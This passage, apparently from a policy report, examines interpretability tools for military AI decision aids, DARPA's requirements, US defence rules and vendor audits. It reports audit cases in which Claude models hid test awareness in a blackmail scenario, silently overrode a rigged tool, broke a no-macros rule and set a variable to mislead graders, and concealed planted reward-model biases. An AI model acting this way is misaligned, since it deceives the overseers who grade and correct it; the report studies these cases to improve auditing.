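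Karny and colleagues validated the scores by instructing the model how strongly to express each trait. The scores tracked those levels very well, but many lie-detector probes also did well until researchers separated lying from following instructions. The scores may be less reliable when a trait develops without any instruction. A military trial would also have to judge participants' answers against what the model went on to do. If it treated the display's readings as the right answers, participants could score well by copying them.

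Giving people more direct access to a model's workings has not yet had a clear benefit. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool for activation patching. In one exercise, a user drags part of the model's computation from a prompt about a tower in Paris into a prompt about the Colosseum, and the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris. The researchers compared the tool with an existing teaching tool in a test with 61 non-experts, and the results on what people learned were inconclusive.

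### Putting the findings on an operator's screen

For the command post, the three kinds of tool might produce displays like these invented ones:

| Tool | What the screen might display | A likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Model treats map as outdated: 0.82" | There is an 82% chance that the map is outdated |
| Removal test | Four bars, the longest for the informant's statement | The informant is the most reliable source |
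| Activation verbaliser | "Military site on an old map, probably an army headquarters" | The assistant has established that the building is a headquarters |

The probe's score most needs restating in plain terms. A score of 0.82 isn't a probability unless testers have checked it against real outcomes, and even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. "Of the last 100 warnings like this one, 15 were right" would be less misleading than the score, and an officer could weigh it against the time a check would take. The system would need a record of past warnings and their outcomes to produce such a statement.

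The bars resemble an older type of explanation that lists the factors behind a prediction. Marusich and colleagues cite a review that found these explanations usually don't improve decisions more than the prediction alone does. Bars for whole reports may do better because they give the user a reason to open the informant's statement. The Israeli experiments give some indirect support for this, since access to source data changed what participants approved. Removal tests could help choose which sources to display, and might reveal some that the rationale leaves out.

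The verbaliser's text is the easiest to read, and that is its main danger. Its details are often false, and a fluent description of the assistant's activations could lead people to follow wrong predictions, as neutral reasons from GPT-4o did. Nobody appears to have tested this on readers, so the experiments on written explanations are the closest guide for now. Their results are a reason not to show verbaliser text to operators.

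### Standard military symbols

Officers under time pressure often work from maps and symbols instead of paragraphs. In *Symbolic Mediation of Language-Based Decision Support in Tactical Contexts*, Nias, Baddol and colleagues propose converting a language model's output into symbols from MIL-STD-2525, the US military's standard set. Software would pick out the objects, locations and affiliations in the model's text, and fixed rules would match them to symbols. The text would stay on the screen next to the symbols. For the command post, the officer might see the standard symbol for an enemy headquarters at the building's position on the map.

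If the text were too vague or incomplete for the rules, the software would display no symbol. Nias and colleagues consider a missing symbol useful because it alerts the officer to ambiguity in the model's answer. This feature is sensible, but it only catches doubt that appears in the text, so a mistaken recommendation stated confidently would still produce a clear symbol.

The design also takes its information from what the model writes, so it would reproduce an unfaithful rationale in symbols. A symbol may look more authoritative than the sentence behind it, since officers are used to seeing the same symbols for units that people have confirmed. The approach could be adapted for interpretability tools. For instance, the system might add a mark to the headquarters symbol when a removal test shows that the recommendation depends on a single source. Nias and colleagues have not tested their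 system with users and don't claim that it improves decisions.

### The experiment that is missing

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call the effect of generative AI on human cognition and decision making "unexplored", although the US Army has been trying out the technology in planning exercises. An experiment on interpretability tools could begin with existing methods. Officers would receive recommendations already known to be sound or flawed, in one of four versions: alone, with the model's rationale, with an interpretability tool's reading of the model's internals, or with both. The researchers would record how many flawed recommendations the officers caught, how many sound ones they rejected, and how long they took.

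A fifth group should see readings from an unrelated case. The cadets responded to a description of testing that had no connection with accuracy, so officers might become more careful, or more trusting, just because a display looks scientific. If the fifth group did as well as the group with real readings, the content of the real readings would have contributed nothing.

Such an experiment need not be very large. Suppose that officers catch 40% of flawed recommendations with the rationale and 55% with the reading. By the standard formula, a study would need about 170 judgments of flawed recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each officer judged five flawed cases among a larger number of sound ones, that would take 34 officers per group, or 170 officers in all. The real number would be somewhat higher, because one officer's five judgments are not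 independent. To test whether officers keep reading the warnings, the study would also need to have them work with the system for days, with flaws as rare as they are in practice.

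## How laboratories and defence bodies use model inspection, and the access it needs

AI laboratories already use inspection tools for assurance, without waiting for experiments on how users respond to them. Anthropic has published a detailed example from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The team used a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in words, and then used other methods to check what the descriptions suggested. Defence bodies appear to have published no comparable audit. They have mostly published research plans and general rules.

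### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the verbaliser's descriptions of one message that got a reply in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka", which seemed the obvious cue, appeared in the message. The model still replied in Russian after the team changed "vodka" to "champagne".

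They then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions named the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to be treating the user as a non-native speaker on very little evidence.

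This suggested that somebody might have translated foreign-language prompts into English for training and left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for slight signs of a user's "real" language. The team later found training examples that fitted this description.

The last step makes this a strong case, because the training examples are evidence from outside both the model and the verbaliser. It doesn't prove that those examples caused the behaviour, and retraining the model without them would be a better test. It's also hard to know how much the verbaliser contributed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that older Claude models could often guess the causes of such behaviours from a short description. In another of Anthropic's cases, the model repeatedly answered 48 even though its calculations gave 24. The team already suspected that it had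 memorised maths problems with wrong answers before anyone used the verbaliser.

### A tool that returned 492

In a second audit case, testers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. They had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The instructions also described the tool's output as hidden from the user.

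The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 before the tool ran and then used that figure. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to mislead anyone.

The team tested the explanation with an attribution graph, which traces how internal features contribute to an answer. Features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the "ends in 91" features had more influence. This supports the claim that an early calculation outweighed the tool's output, but it doesn't test the team's reading of the references to deception.

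A decision aid could ignore a sensor in the same way. Suppose drone video shows that the supposed command post has stood empty for a week, but the assistant learned during training that the building was an army headquarters. It recommends the listing and doesn't mention what the video shows. The arithmetic model happened to be right when it ignored its tool, but here the sensor would be right.

In the arithmetic case, a few lines of ordinary software could have caught the conflict by comparing the tool's number with the model's. Anthropic first noticed the behaviour through automated tests of what the model did. The inspection tools helped explain the fault, and that explanation matters more to engineers who have to repair it or reviewers who want to know when it might happen again.

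### Test awareness that models don't write down

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in service. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer is having an affair and will shut it down, and the test checks whether Claude resorts to blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning expressed no suspicion that the scenario was staged. But one of the verbaliser's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

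To measure how often the model suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model judge whether the tokens' descriptions referred to a test. They counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions did. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the evaluated model never wrote that it suspected a test.

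The 5% threshold is low. The team based it on 50 ordinary coding sessions, of which the method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing tests. With a sample that small, the true rate in ordinary sessions could be as high as 14%. A response also counts as test-aware if the judge flags any one of its 50 descriptions, so if the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of responses would count.

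Experiments that changed the model's activations gave more convincing results. The researchers found an activation pattern that distinguished a prompt saying that the model was being tested from a matched prompt that didn't. Adding this pattern to the activations increased measured awareness of being tested on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced that awareness. They recommend using the measure only for comparisons, because a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

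A related case came from an audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros (shortcuts that run a stored series of commands), but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions referred to misleading whoever would grade the work, which the written output never mentioned. A reviewer could have seen from the script that the variable was false, but the descriptions suggested a motive.

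Military trials could have the same problem. Exercise reports tend to be tidy and to use invented place names, so an assistant might recognise them and warn about an outdated map in the exercise but not in service. Assurance staff could compare measured awareness in trials and in real use, then make the trials more realistic until the difference shrinks. They could also ask the model afterwards whether the material came from a test. This requires far fewer resources, but asking may prompt the model to make new inferences, and the answer depends on its honesty. Anthropic planned to add the verbaliser's measure to its later audits.

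### Searching for a planted fault

The audits of Claude had no list of known faults to check the findings against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried their tool on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers had planted a fault. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and avoiding advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal this.

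An AI investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to find the root cause. It sometimes succeeded without seeing any training data, using only a verbaliser and conversation with the model. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and read verbaliser output describing this as a known bias of reward models. Features from a sparse autoencoder pointed to chocolate in recipes but not to what the odd behaviours had in common.

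The advantage depended on what else the investigator could use. When it could search only the first stage of the training data, it found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the verbaliser added nothing. The verbaliser also did not significantly increase the number of separate biases found. The choice of layer mattered too, because the output of verbalisers trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the reward models behind them.

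Two choices in the experiment may have favoured the verbaliser. It began as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented study, and its descriptions could have come partly from that knowledge instead of the activations. This may matter little to an auditor looking for a hidden fault, but it would matter to an investigator asking what caused one answer. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, after deciding that the earlier scheme undervalued it. They checked the new scheme against 22 reports they had marked by hand, so the change is defensible, but it probably helped tools that supply such evidence.

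An auditor acting for a military buyer may be able to find a hidden fault in a model without the supplier's training data, but would still need access to the model itself.

### What DARPA wants from interpretability

DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide published in June 2026 for university teams seeking research funding, may be the fullest official US statement of what armed forces need from these tools. DARPA prepared it with guidance from the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It draws on a January 2026 workshop where eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the main problems.

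DARPA's aim is "operational interpretability", by which it means methods that suit particular users and are shown to work on benchmarks resembling real missions. Different users would therefore need different outputs. An officer at the command post might get one line naming the report to open, while a reviewer gets the results of several hundred test cases and an investigator gets a record that can be rerun.

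The guide also sets a high standard of evidence. DARPA objects that many current methods show only that some feature mattered. It wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how they will behave under stress, and how they change during operation. A probe that accurately detects "outdated map" does not meet this standard, because the model may not use that information. A removal test shows that the map changed the recommendation, but not how. An officer can usually manage without knowing the mechanism, but an engineer predicting how the assistant will behave in a new theatre of war may need to know it.

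DARPA warns that software which generates explanations may produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. The warning applies to both self-generated rationales and activation verbalisers. DARPA proposes verifying explanations continuously so that they don't become a new source of error. It doesn't specify how, and the experiments on verbalisers suggest that this will be difficult.

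Agents pose another challenge, because people need to know why a system took a series of actions, not just why a model wrote a particular word. Researchers would have to trace how an agent sets goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory. When an agent goes wrong, the tools should give people hypotheses to test, perhaps by matching its behaviour to the "fingerprint" of a common failure. Anthropic's audits followed a similar procedure, but on single conversations instead of long operations.

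DARPA also asks for ways to explain failures that emerge after many interactions, without access to a model's internals. It very likely expects armed forces to depend on some models whose internals they can't inspect.

According to DARPA, companies neglect the problems in the guide because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. This is only partly true of interpretability tools, since Anthropic audits its models with them and Google runs probes in Gemini. But companies have less reason to study what a staff officer needs. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, and a nonprofit organisation will run the forum that selects and funds projects. The guide doesn't oblige any military office to use the results. DARPA promised to update the guide every six months, so the next edition should appear around December 2026.

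### What the rules require people to explain

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Staff must therefore be able to explain the technology, but the rule doesn't require the system to explain each decision. An engineer who could describe a model's design, data and test results might satisfy it without knowing why the model had picked out a particular building.

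The directive has separate rules for what operators see. A trained operator must be able to understand the interface readily, get clear feedback on the system's status, and know how to switch functions on and off. These rules don't require the system to give reasons for a recommendation. The duty to design such systems falls mainly on the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies.

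The directive excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. A stand-alone assistant at the command post would fall outside it, even if a strike later relied on the assistant's listing. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI are worded more broadly and require relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the department's AI capabilities, which would include the assistant. But like the directive, they concern the technology and its development, not the reasons for a particular output.

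The directive may have changed since, though no new text appears to be public. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* noted that it was unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall under the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring decision support under the directive but would require a new definition.

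The White House memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but doesn't mention explanations or interpretability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it. An armed force could arguably do this by monitoring outputs alone. The memorandum also places accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators, as Nguyen and Horowitz discuss for the Council on Foreign Relations. The assurance staff who judge these systems would therefore mostly work for the organisation that wants to use them.

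Testing rules may matter more than the definition of a weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive doesn't set specific testing protocols for AI and leaves them to guidance from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The White House memorandum ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, and officials may classify some of them. If those methods include hint tests or removal tests, they could do more to expose unfaithful rationales than a general duty to be explainable.

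NATO and British policy mostly address human responsibility. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes NATO's principles as requiring appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility, and UK defence policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight". NATO also lists explainability and traceability as a principle, and Britain lists understanding. Both policies cover military AI in general, so they should apply to decision-support systems. Neither prescribes a written rationale or an inspection tool, and the word "appropriate" leaves the choice to whoever runs the programme.

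Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the American rules to go further. They would make a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI targeting, and have operators review every AI-generated target at each stage. They would also preserve chains of thought and logs so that outputs are explainable and auditable, which again depends on the reasoning being faithful. A less demanding proposal avoids that problem by having suppliers declare the limits of their models' interpretability, so that buyers at least know which questions the supplier can't answer.

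### Who can open the model

Whatever the rules demand, a customer can use only the methods that its access allows. For the command-post assistant, access comes in roughly four levels:

| What the customer can obtain | What that permits | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and text out | Hint tests, removing reports, comparing answers with tool logs | Any customer that controls the prompt |
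| Activations | Running existing probes and verbalisers | The vendor, or anyone running an open-weight model |
| Weights | Training verbalisers, tracing features, altering the model | The vendor, or anyone running an open-weight model |
| Training data | Finding the origin of a fault, as with the wrong-language replies | Usually only the vendor |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that eight leading AI companies agreed in May 2026 to deploy their capabilities on the Pentagon's classified networks. Such a deployment doesn't by itself let the Pentagon read a model's activations, because a company can install a model on a government computer in a form that only accepts prompts and returns answers. It is unclear whether the eight agreements provide more access than this.

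Vendors have reasons to refuse wider access, since their weights are their main asset and detailed internal readings could help someone copy a model. The White House memorandum orders agencies to help protect American models from this kind of theft. As a compromise, the vendor could build a probe and supply only its scores, which the customer could check against its own labelled cases without seeing the weights. But the customer would depend on the vendor to build a probe for each new concern, and the vendor would learn what those concerns are.

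An open-weight model avoids most of these restrictions, and an army with a few specialists could train probes for one today. But the army might have to accept a less capable model, and it would seldom get the full training data. A headquarters can still run removal tests on a closed model.

### Secrecy and computing cost

Inspecting a model on a classified network also raises secrecy problems. The verbaliser, the software that reads its output and the people who interpret that output all have to work on the network, so a vendor's interpretability staff would need security clearances. Activation oracles can partly reconstruct the text around an activation, so saved activations from a secret report could reveal what the report says. A force should classify them at the same level as the report.

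Storage is a smaller problem, as long as nobody tries to save everything. Suppose a model has 80 layers and uses 8,000 numbers per token at each layer, at two bytes per number. Four reports totalling 2,700 tokens would produce about 43 megabytes of activations at one layer and 3.5 gigabytes across all of them, while the text itself is a few dozen kilobytes at most. Recomputing the activations if an investigation needs them is more practical. This requires the old version of the model, so the contract should require the vendor to keep it for as long as an inquiry might take to begin.

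Probes take very little computing power to run, but verbalisers need much more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a verbaliser for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, and the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 advanced AI chips, or 576 chip-hours. A defence ministry could easily afford that. Training verbalisers for the largest commercial models would take far more computing power, and the researchers warn that the expense could be prohibitive.

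Running the tool is a bigger obstacle. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, perhaps 15 to 25 pages. An agent that scans intelligence continuously would pass that length quickly. Assurance staff would have to select short stretches to describe, probably using a method that needs less compute, such as a probe or a removal test.

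### New versions and several agents

Any update to a model can make the tools used to inspect it less accurate. The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that vendors can't materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval, so staff would learn of an update in time to retest. But the memorandum also orders the rapid adoption of the newest models from several vendors, which would give staff more models to test and less time for each.

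Staff would need roughly 200 flawed cases for each model version to detect a fall in a probe's catch rate from 90% to 80%, by the standard formula for independent samples. They would need fewer if they reused the same cases each time. If eight vendors each released four updates a year, staff would have to run 32 retests a year. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalisers seemed to work across related versions of a model, but didn't study this carefully.

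DARPA suggests running the old and new versions of a system on the same cases and comparing their behaviour. This is sensible even for a customer without access to the model's internals. If the new version recommends listing 12 buildings from a standard set and the old version rejected those buildings, staff know which cases to examine first.

Systems made of several agents are harder to inspect. Suppose one agent summarises the informant's statement and leaves out its date, a second ranks possible targets, and a third writes the recommendation. Readings from the third agent could all be accurate and still not reveal the missing date, because that agent never received it. Staff could remove the summary and see that it affected the recommendation, but they would have to test the whole chain, starting from the original statement, to trace the omission to the first agent.

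Tool errors also compound across agents. If a tool reads each of five agents correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads all five correctly only 59% of the time. The agents may also come from different companies, some of which allow no access to their models' internals. For such systems, a complete log of what each agent received, wrote and did is probably more useful than a detailed reading of any one agent. Headquarters could keep such logs now, although they would be large.

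### What a vendor's audit can prove

At present, only the vendor of a closed model can carry out an audit like Anthropic's in full. Such an audit can establish that a particular fault exists. For example, the explanation for the wrong-language replies led to faulty data that people could find. An audit provides much weaker evidence that a model has no serious faults. If 1,000 realistic trials revealed none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 13,000 recommendations, as many as the targets US forces struck in the Iran campaign, could include about 39 faults.

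Even that estimate holds only for the version and conditions the vendor tested. A military customer may add its own instructions, connect the model to Maven or train it further on classified material. Verbalisers may also miss some kinds of tampering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model might be unable to describe the trigger for a planted backdoor (a hidden instruction that activates only under certain conditions), even where other internal methods could detect it.

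A vendor could also reasonably fear that auditors' advice against some military use would count against it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon acted against Anthropic after the company refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The White House memorandum now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Pentagon has also ordered its vendors to remove Claude, and the published audits of Claude reveal little about the models that replace it.

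A customer can rely less on the vendor's word by asking for specific evidence. The vendor should identify the exact version it audited and provide a way to check that the installed copy matches, such as a cryptographic signature. It should say which findings a second method confirmed and how many of the tool's suggestions were wrong, since a few published successes can't establish a success rate. It should also run the model on test cases that the customer wrote and kept secret.

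The customer could also test the auditors by adapting the experiment with the planted fault. A government test centre, working with the vendor, might prepare 20 copies of a model and train ten of them to trust outdated maps, without telling the auditors which ten. If the auditors found eight of the faulty copies and wrongly flagged one of the others, the customer would have a rough estimate of how reliable a clean report from them is. The White House memorandum calls for an AI test range for national security, subject to funding, which would be a natural place to run this test.
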